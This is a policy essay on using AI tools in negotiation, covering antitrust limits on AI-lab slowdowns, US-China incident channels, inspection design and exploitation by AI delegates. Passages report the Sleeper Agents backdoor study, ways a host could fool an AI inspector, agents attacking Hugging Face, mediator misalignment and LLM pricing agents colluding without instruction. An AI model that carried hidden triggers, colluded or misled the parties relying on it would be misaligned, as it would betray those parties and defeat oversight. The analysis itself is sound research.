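The closest precedent for sharing technical details is a 2014 statement on cyber threats by the two federal competition agencies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers information such as signs of an attack, but not prices, output or strategic plans. If companies register a joint research project, a statute limits private damages to actual losses instead of the usual triple, but this protection is only partial. European law is at least as direct about agreements to slow development, since the EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", with an exception for some that benefit consumers.

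Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption by October. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption.

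Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading laboratory that has a concern. General guidance is scarce because, as the American Action Forum notes, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have been seeking comments on a replacement.

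Guidance would make joint safety work less risky, but customers could still sue over an agreement to slow down, because a letter from the Justice Department states only what the department intends to do. Full protection would require an act of Congress.

Using an AI mediator would not avoid the legal problem either, because competitors who coordinate through an intermediary can still be breaking the law. Keeping each company's plans secret from the others removes one danger, but not the joint delay, which the law is most likely to prohibit. Companies could more safely use a mediator to agree on a common format for incident reports or a shared test for dangerous abilities.

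### What better negotiation could add

In 2026, the companies' leaders answered one another in public within hours and already agreed on the general aim, but they had no lawful way to make a joint slowdown binding. This counts against the idea that poor negotiation was the main obstacle.

Still, they had not agreed on the terms, which a mediator could help them settle. Amodei wants regulators to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, but he has not proposed values for the thresholds. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They would base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let companies pass the first one only if people could still monitor the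 models.

The two plans could be combined, with perplexity used to decide when a model is advanced enough to trigger Amodei's waiting period. An AI mediator could check which past models each threshold would have applied to and how long each company would have waited. It could also find problems early. For example, companies could not compare their results if each chose its own text, because perplexity depends on the text that a model has to predict.

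The companies would also have to agree on who loses what under a pause. A pause that starts today preserves today's ranking, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic made its proposal while it was winning. A lagging company might demand a shorter wait, or access to the leader's safety research, before agreeing. Because this is ordinary bargaining over several issues, searching for packages of terms can help. Anthropic's 14-day wait already favours rivals that are behind, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. But making the terms more favourable to laggards reduces what the leader gains from signing.

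Companies outside the deal are harder to handle. If four developers pause, the fifth has fewer active competitors and can hire their impatient staff and win their customers. An AI adviser could estimate how much that is worth and help the four design an offer to the fifth, but it cannot give them the means to punish a refusal. Amodei has concluded that voluntary rules are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He wants the law to cover every frontier company.

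According to Punto Informatico, a Democratic majority in the new Congress could improve the chances of such a law, but Trump could veto it. Some lawmakers want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Negotiation tools would probably be more useful after a law had passed than before. A regulator with the power to block a model would have to decide how to measure capabilities, which research to exempt and how long each wait should last. The companies would know far more about these questions than the regulator, and would have reasons to slant their answers. A tool that could compare their submissions with evaluators' reports might improve the terms, which the regulator could then enforce.

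## International agreements on AI

Unlike a national law, which can bind every AI company in one country, a promise between the United States and China has no court to enforce it. The two governments began regular talks on AI in 2026. They agree on several general aims but have published very little detail, so their talks are a good case for working out what negotiation tools could add.

### What the two governments have agreed

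China and the United States began talks on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue in November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th, apparently of November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and neither side appears to have announced a result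 by the start of December.

Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

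### One dialogue with two names

The US government calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese government calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", but the Chinese foreign ministry's statement kept "AI".

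The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, while most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. One VOA article uses both meanings. It describes SI as another name for AI, then quotes a Meta executive's warning about a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans.

This difference in wording could matter in a binding text. If an ordinary American coding model broke into a Chinese power company, a duty to report "AI incidents" would cover the break-in. But if the English version said "super intelligence incidents", a later US administration could argue that it had nothing to report because the model wasn't superintelligent.

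A definition can solve this while letting each side keep its preferred name. The agreement could define "SI" in the English text and "AI" in the Chinese text as any system that meets the same stated description. Carter's letter to Begin after Camp David did something similar for disputed place names. An LLM could draft the definition and check that every later clause makes sense with it.

Translation causes problems that are harder to see. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text about "AI safety incidents" could also cover a stolen model or a deliberate cyberattack. Descriptions of the channel already differ on what it covers. A caption in Gilad Abiri's November 2026 essay for Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, refers to "AI-related incidents", while United Daily News describes a channel for major emergencies, a much narrower category.

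The military agreement has a similar problem even in English. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. When a ship's defences have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, as they may, the first version would require a person to take part, but the second might not. A drafting tool could easily flag the difference, but only the two governments can say which version they meant.

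### Working out what the incident channel should cover

Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash.

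Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists similar gaps. China and the United States need to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also have to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

An AI adviser could start by collecting each government's existing definitions and turning them into rules precise enough to test. The table applies three possible rules to four past events. In each case, the government of the country where the system's operator is based would have to notify the other.

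| Event | Rule 1: an AI system acts without permission and enters computers in the other country | Rule 2: the same, but in any country | Rule 3: AI plays a large part in serious harm or a break-in, intended or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents hack an Australian government data portal, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spies use Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organizations, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
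| Trading programs contribute to a sudden fall in US share prices, 2010 | No | No | Yes, if these programs count as AI |

Rule 1 would have produced no alerts, assuming OpenAI's agents reached no computers in China. Rule 3 would cover all four events, but it would require governments to report their own spying, which they won't do. Anthropic attributed the 2025 attacks, for example, to a group backed by the Chinese state. Rule 2 is more realistic, but the US government might not want to tell China about every embarrassing accident that affects only Americans or Australians.

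Extending Rule 1 to cover an AI system that *may* enter computers in the other country could help. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which followed Chernobyl, similarly requires a state to notify others when radiation has crossed a border or may do so. With this change, Rule 1 would apply to both OpenAI incidents for as long as the agents were loose, but would still exclude spying and ordinary trading programs. An LLM could test the new wording on hundreds of invented variations and show negotiators the ones on which their two governments would disagree.

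Reporting deadlines should be compared in the same way. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules from the same year give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. A report after 15 days would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding between nuclear powers, but after four hours a developer may not know that its own agents are responsible. Two messages would address both problems, as the first could say within hours only that something may be wrong, and the second could give the facts within days.

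The text also has to list what each side must disclose. A first alert might include:

- when the operator noticed the problem, and whether the system is still running
- what kind of system it is, and who operates it
- which outside computers it has reached or tried to reach
- the network addresses and stolen passwords it is using
- a named official who can answer questions at any hour

The reporting side could withhold the model and the method the agents used to escape, but it should share the addresses and passwords, because they make the alert believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that an AI break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. A government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, but it would be reluctant to hand over the information its victim needed to stop the attack. Sharing that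 information is therefore the kind of costly signal that Fearon's theory requires.

Each government could do all this preparation with its own AI advisers, then exchange drafts in English and Chinese. This preparation wouldn't ensure that anyone answers an alert. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since. An AI channel could also be suspended or little used unless the text requires both sides to keep it open during other disputes.

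### Why checking can be harder than bargaining

An incident channel doesn't ask either country to slow down, but a pause would. Suppose, as in the race between two companies, that keeping a pause is worth 3 to a state and cheating is worth 4. If q is the chance that the other side detects cheating and F is the penalty, cheating is worth 4 − qF on average. It doesn't pay when

qF ≥ 1.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least 4 if the chance of detection is 25 percent, but a penalty of 2 is enough if the chance is 50 percent. Both states would have reason to cheat whenever the chance of detection times the penalty is below 1, even if a mediator found perfectly fair terms for a pause.

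The main penalty available between rival states is to end the pause. With the companies' payoffs, the cheater then loses 2 for every year the pause would still have lasted. The penalty is 4 if the other side catches the cheater with two years left, 2 with one year left, and zero in the final year. Cheating is therefore hardest to deter near the end of a pause with a fixed end date. The two sides could avoid this by renewing the pause regularly, well before it expires, or by adding another penalty, such as the loss of access to chips.

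Mistakes make deterrence more expensive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability r, honesty is worth 3 − rF, and the condition becomes

(q − r)F ≥ 1.

If a cheater has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least four times the gain from cheating to deter it. A 5 percent chance of falsely accusing a compliant party raises that to five times. Harsher penalties also make each false accusation more damaging, so better inspection is usually preferable.

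Disputes over verification have blocked international agreements. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The Americans thought they needed enough inspections to deter cheating, and the Soviets suspected the inspectors of being spies, so a mediator's compromise of five might not have satisfied either side.

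Some commitments about AI are especially hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement. An inspector could confirm that a weapon has an approval button, but it would be much harder to show that an officer thinks before pressing it, or that the software will still require approval next month.

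Negotiation tools can help by looking for terms that are easier to check. A limit on the number of chips in large data centres is a crude substitute for a limit on dangerous abilities, but chips are easier to detect because they use electricity and take up space. If the penalty for cheating is four times the gain, a crude limit with a 30 percent chance of detection deters cheating, while a better-designed limit with a 10 percent chance does not.

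### Inspecting without learning everything

The Soviet fear of spies has an AI version, because anyone who can confirm what a laboratory is training could probably also learn how. An AI inspector might avoid this by examining secret records, answering a few agreed questions and then forgetting everything else. In the 1990s American, Russian and international experts worked on a simpler device of this kind for nuclear warheads. It took secret measurements inside a closed box and showed only a green or red light. An AI inspection could have four steps:

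1. **Agreed questions.** Both states approve a short list and the permitted answers. For example: "Did this site train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations between January and June?" The inspector may answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
2. **Data access.** The host connects the inspector to chip logs, electricity records and training files. The inspector runs on a machine inside the site, with no connection to the outside.
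3. **Report.** The inspector writes its answers in a fixed form. The host can check that the form contains nothing extra but cannot change the answers.
4. **Deletion.** Both sides watch technicians destroy the machine's memory. They keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which reveals nothing useful about them but shows later whether anyone has altered a file.

The inspector sees only the records the host provides, and the host can falsify them. Comparing different kinds of records makes falsification harder, since a log showing idle chips would conflict with a month of high electricity use. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model during training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to check that they got the same result. To deceive them, the host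 would have to invent an entire training history that inspectors could reproduce.

Undeclared sites are a bigger problem because inspectors never visit them. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but the relevant computers may be outside the country under inspection. Chinese companies have rented Southeast Asian data centres with advanced American chips to train their models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. An inspector who visited every site in China would have missed that training. The US government can trace some American chips through sales records, but this will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips.

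The last problem is proving that the program that ran was the approved inspector. Trusted hardware can produce this proof, but an intelligence service with physical access may be able to forge it. Each state could supply one machine, and the states could run the same inspection on both and compare the results. The host would then have to corrupt the other state's machine as well as its own to pass off a false report.

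Even if the inspection program is genuine, a host with a copy of it can privately test thousands of sets of false records until one passes. Choosing some of the checks at random on the day of the inspection would help, as would human inspectors who can ask to see a locked room.

### Whose model could mediate

Both states would also have to trust whatever model helps them negotiate. If an American company's model mediated, its developer might be able to read China's submissions, and the US government could pressure the developer. The US would have the same fears about a Chinese model, and Bessent has described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as "dangerous". Neither government is likely to accept its rival's model for anything more sensitive than checking a translation.

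Two governments can inspect an open-weight model and each run the same file on its own machines, which removes the developer's access. But inspection can't show that the model is impartial. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A developer could hide a preference for one country in the same way. Each government could also search its own copy for wording that sways the model.

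Each government could instead use its own model, and a clause would go forward only if both models approved it. Suppose each model wrongly accepts a bad clause 10 percent of the time and correctly accepts a good one 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a bad clause 1 percent of the time, but a good one only 64 percent. The protection is weaker if the models make the same mistakes, which is plausible because they are trained on much of the same text. This option suits the incident channel, where a clause that only one model approves could go to human negotiators.

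A third state or the United Nations could host the system, but it would still need a model from some developer, and staff and hardware that both sides trust. If Singapore, a plausible host, ran the system, the United States could influence which machines it used. Since 19 November, Washington has required licences to ship advanced AI chips there, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A UN role also looks unlikely for now. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say.

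For drafting, the best starting point is probably for each state to use its own model, with both models required to agree on the text, because neither state then has to share its secrets with anyone. These models can't replace a confidential mediator, though, because a model without access to the other side's limits can't determine whether any deal would be acceptable to both. Secret bargaining would therefore still need a shared system.

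### Safety work that rivals can share

Some safety research helps two rival countries without helping either catch up. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival chances to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. The paper analyses risks and does not test actual cooperation, but nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of checking that tests stayed within a size limit. In 1990 both countries ratified the treaty containing that limit.

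The incident channel fits these criteria well because it is a shared protocol. Testing models before release is more delicate. Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such tests, and Abiri also argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before release. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains questions that would interest someone trying to build one, and the results show what the model can do. The two sides could share general methods and practise them on harmless tasks without sharing the dangerous questions or the scores.

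### How far the talks could go

A grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times. Other analysts think even the existing talks are at risk. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Beijing doesn't know whom in Washington it can talk to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation after the new US Congress meets in January.

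That risk is greater because the dialogue is part of the trade talks. The tariff truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, officials may stop meeting about AI as well.

After conversations with people involved in AI policy in China and the United States, Yuyuan Tantian reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the outlet that his state could move first and build trust. California, where many leading AI companies are based, can set reporting rules for its own companies, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. Despite his speech in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

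A deal could also cover trade in chips. China wants better chips, and the United States wants to know what Chinese companies do with them, so the United States could offer licences in return for inspections of the data centres that use the chips. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence, and attributes this to China's efforts to build its own. If he is right, licences may be worth less to China than the United States assumes, and they will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

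These views conflict less than they seem to, because Chan doubts that a treaty is possible, while the optimists mostly hope for definitions and reporting rules. A reporting rule requires little trust, since neither country has to stop developing AI and each can check the other's alerts against its own intelligence. A pause would require reliable inspections and a penalty both sides take seriously, and Washington would have to agree to it despite believing that the US is winning. Bessent has called keeping the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chan thinks confidence in that lead gives Trump more freedom to discuss AI with China, but it also gives him less reason to accept a limit.

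## Exploitation, collusion and how to guard against them

A party that knows what the other side wants can use that knowledge to find a trade that suits both sides, or to take more for itself. Software makes it easier to do either. It can also help groups reach agreements that harm everyone else, such as when companies fix prices.

### How knowledge of the other side becomes an advantage

In the three-issue example of Adjusted Winner, A scores the issues 60, 30 and 10, B scores them 50, 10 and 40, and honest reports give each side about 62.7 points. If A learns B's scores, perhaps from a leaked file or because B's AI delegate answered a leading question, A can report 51, 11 and 38 instead of its true scores.

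A still outbids B on issues 1 and 2, by one point each, and B still gets issue 3. But A's two issues now appear to be worth 62 points to it instead of 90, so A has to hand over less to even out the totals. It gives up a fraction t of issue 1, where

62 − 51t = 40 + 50t.

So t is 22/101, or about 22 percent, compared with 45 percent under honest reports. By its true scores, A ends with 90 − 60t, or about 76.9 points, and B with 40 + 50t, or about 50.9. On the reported scores, each side appears to have received 50.9 points, so B has no reason to complain.

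Reporting scores this close to B's is risky. If B's scores were 52, 12 and 36, A would lose both issues it meant to win and end with about 25 points, instead of the 61 it would have got by reporting honestly. A can leave a margin for error by reporting 55, 15 and 30. It would then get about 73 points if its information about B is right and 71 if B's scores are 52, 12 and 36, so even rough knowledge of B's scores is valuable.

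The worst result comes when both sides cheat. Suppose B has also learned A's true scores and reports 59, 29 and 12, while A reports 51, 11 and 38. Issue 2 then goes to B, which cares little about it, and issue 3 goes to A, which cares equally little about it. Each side ends with about 37.3 points, less than the 50 it would have had from splitting every issue equally.

### Whether AI agents can use what they learn

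LLM delegates have so far been surprisingly bad at this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored the results from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal).

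When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Talks also failed more often, in 22 percent of cases instead of 13. The model's written reasoning showed that it had usually identified the buyer's priorities, but it then conceded on them without asking for much in return. Requiring both sides to name a request with every concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

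A party whose secrets leak is poorly protected, because the other side's AI agent can exploit them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated consumer market in which sellers' agents asked buyers' agents for their budgets early in the conversation. Many buyers' agents answered, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. Some sellers' agents then asked for more than the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

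Stronger models may also learn to exploit the other side's leaked priorities. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 LLM agents, and all of them did worse when the conversation contained useful cues about the other side. Friendly cues, for example, led them to concede too much. But the agents failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, gained little even when told its opponent's type, while stronger models had more trouble making decisions under uncertainty. A leak removes some of that uncertainty. In Adjusted Winner, a party can misreport its scores without an LLM, because a short program can calculate the best false report.

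### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a field trial of AI agents with unequal abilities. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their AI agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

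For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about an eighth of the price to either side. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people with the weaker model could not easily make up the difference that way.

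The employees mostly didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also miss a modest preference. If the fairness scale ran from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", complaints from Haiku's buyers and sellers would cancel out in the average.

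The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they exchanged goods from only one run, an all-Opus one. People might examine a deal more closely if it had real consequences for them. Still, a company that gets an acceptable price from a supplier is even less likely to notice a problem, because it never sees what a better delegate would have achieved.

*The Automated but Risky Game* also found that weaker models got worse deals as both buyers and sellers. Its nine models bargained over products ranging from electronics to houses, using actual retail prices. The paper compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, while weaker sellers received 9.5 percent less on average and 14 percent less in the worst case. The average payment in this comparison was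 about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect property sales.

Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A generous budget can therefore cost a party money even if its agent keeps the budget secret.

General ability doesn't reliably predict who will win, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the gain only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept just 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48 percent. A party that buys the highest-ranked model without testing it in the role it will play could be disappointed. Among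 the weakest models, 19.2 percent of contracts left one side with a loss, while the best models signed no such contracts.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors. The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, the final price also followed the opening price much more closely than it followed either side's priorities. A party could exploit this without knowing anything about its opponent. Sealed opening offers, revealed simultaneously, would remove some of the advantage.

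### AI persuasion of people

AI can also gain an advantage over the people in a negotiation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

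The AI also increased donations more than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

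None of this shows that AI can talk a professional negotiator into a bad deal. No professional negotiators took part on either side, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested. The people being persuaded were online participants who lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. A trade official has instructions to follow, colleagues who will read the text, and a minister who will question a higher tariff. The conversations were also written exchanges between strangers, whereas diplomats often know each other and meet in person.

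Even so, two of the findings suggest easy precautions. A delegation facing an AI delegate could insist on short messages and take its time to answer. It could also wait before signing. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study didn't measure how much of the effect fades in a few days, which is all the time many negotiators have.

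### A biased or compromised mediator

If both sides use the best available AI, its developer gains influence over both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. A developer whose model mediates could favour one side even more directly.

In the earlier trade of X for Y, each party gets 30 points if there is no deal. Both would accept a package that gives them 70 points each, but B would also accept one that gives A 85 and B 35, because 35 is still better than no deal. A mediator biased towards A could propose the second package. If the mediator can use any rule to choose a package, B can't show that the mediator did anything wrong.

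The parties can make such a bias easier to catch by agreeing on a rule beforehand. Nash's rule, for example, selects 70–70, which an auditor with access to both sides' scores could confirm. The parties could also submit the same invented case twice with the countries' names swapped and check that the terms swap too. This test would miss a bias that appears only in real cases. If an unbiased mediator would give A the better half of the deal 50 percent of the time and a biased one 60 percent, an auditor would need about 200 comparable cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company renewing supplier contracts may have that many cases, but two governments will not.

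An attacker could do more damage by making a confidential mediator wrongly announce that no deal is possible. Each party would conclude that the other's limits were too far from its own, and neither could discover the mistake because both keep their limits secret. A third country that benefits from the conflict would have good reason to try this. Running the parties' reports through a second system, built and guarded by other people, would help, but it would also give an attacker who only wants the secrets a second place to steal them from.

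The AI system might also pursue aims that nobody gave it, which researchers call misalignment. This would be particularly dangerous in negotiating infrastructure, because a mediator has access to every party's limits and the parties act on its recommendations. If one model served as A's delegate, B's delegate and the mediator, a single flaw could affect all three.

Some people think attackers are a more urgent worry than the AI systems themselves, because much of the work needs systems only slightly better than today's, while secretly steering negotiations over a long period would take far more ability. That may be right about long-term scheming, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any such plan. One precaution is to run an older, simpler model alongside the newer one and investigate when they disagree. Many disagreements would arise because the newer model had found a better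 deal, so investigators would have to spend time on false alarms.

### Cartels, coups and threats

The problems that stop companies from pausing AI development also stop them from fixing prices. A cartel has to agree on prices that suit members with different costs, and then catch any member that secretly undercuts the others. A confidential mediator could do both by collecting each company's costs, recommending prices and checking sales records, and it could then delete the evidence.

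In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords based partly on their private data. The parties later agreed to settle. AI agents may be able to collude even without a shared intermediary. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that LLM pricing agents in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

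Coup plotters have the same difficulty as companies that will pause only if enough others do. Each will join only if the group is large enough, and every approach to a possible member risks exposure. If one in twenty people would report being approached, a plotter who approaches twenty people has a 64 percent chance of being reported. A system that collected conditional pledges in secret, and revealed them only once enough people had joined, would lower that risk. The government would still have some protection, because an informer could also join.

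The same design can serve people who deserve protection. Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault, has used a version of it to connect people who separately name the same perpetrator. It is therefore hard to ban the design without also losing valuable uses like this one.

Commitment tools, which make promises hard to break, could help parties make deals they can rely on. Forethought warns that these tools could also start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. Suppose A can do 40 points of damage to B while losing 10 itself, and demands 20 points for not doing so. B can refuse, because A would only lose by carrying out the threat. But if A hands the decision to software that it can't switch off, B loses less by giving in. B might commit first to software that never gives in, and A would then have no reason to threaten. But if both commit without knowing that the other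 has, A loses 10 points and B loses 40.

Letting a commitment take effect only if everyone it could harm has agreed to it would separate many promises from threats. B might agree to forfeit a deposit if it breaks a pause, but it would never agree to A's threat. However, the rule binds only people who use that tool, and A could build its own. Forethought also worries that people could lock in decisions before they are wise enough to make them. Expiry dates would reduce that danger, but a promise that expires next year does less to reassure a party that fears an attack in two years.

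### The case for building some tools early

Forethought acknowledges these harms but still wants people to speed up the development of selected tools. It hopes for "defence-favoured" versions, which would help people protect themselves more than they would help anyone harm others. Some premises of its argument are stronger than others.

The stakes are very high, since better coordination could help prevent wars and a reckless AI race. Timing could matter too, because Forethought expects AI to progress so fast that a few months may decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger. But high stakes are a reason to build a tool only if it addresses the actual obstacle. For the AI companies in 2026, the obstacle was enforcement more than negotiation, so verification deserves more of the early effort than a better mediator.

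The second premise is that someone will build these tools anyway, with less thought about the risks. This is plausible, especially for delegates and one-sided advisers, which companies will pay for, but it doesn't justify speeding up their development. Suppose a confidential mediator would arrive in 2031 without help and in 2030 with it. The extra year would bring both better treaties and better-hidden cartels, and the prediction alone isn't enough to judge which matters more. AI companies could use the same reasoning to justify racing, since each can claim that a rival would build the next model anyway.

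If AI mediators will be built anyway, that is a better reason to influence their design than to release one earlier. Early developers may set the standards that later ones copy, such as what a mediator records and who can inspect it. A careful group could influence these choices by writing standards, testing products or building a safer version of an existing tool. It would need to release a tool earlier only if others were unlikely to adopt the standards without seeing them work.

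Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does. That seems right for shared tools, since no rival governments are known to have used an AI mediator together. Diplomats have adopted private AI advisers much faster. Vivian Balakrishnan built his own, and CSIS gave its Ukraine model to one side's negotiators. Without intervention, diplomacy may get tools that favour one side years before it gets tools that serve everyone. This is probably the best reason to support the development of selected shared tools.

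The last premise is that outsiders can actually speed things up. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. It guesses that the gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but many months or even years for those the market neglects. It proposes four main levers:

- **Data and tests.** People could collect examples of good work and design ways to score performance. Developers tend to improve whatever a popular test measures, so the choice of score matters. A test that rewards the points one side claims would encourage exploitation, while one that rewards joint gains would not reward a party for taking more of the same total.
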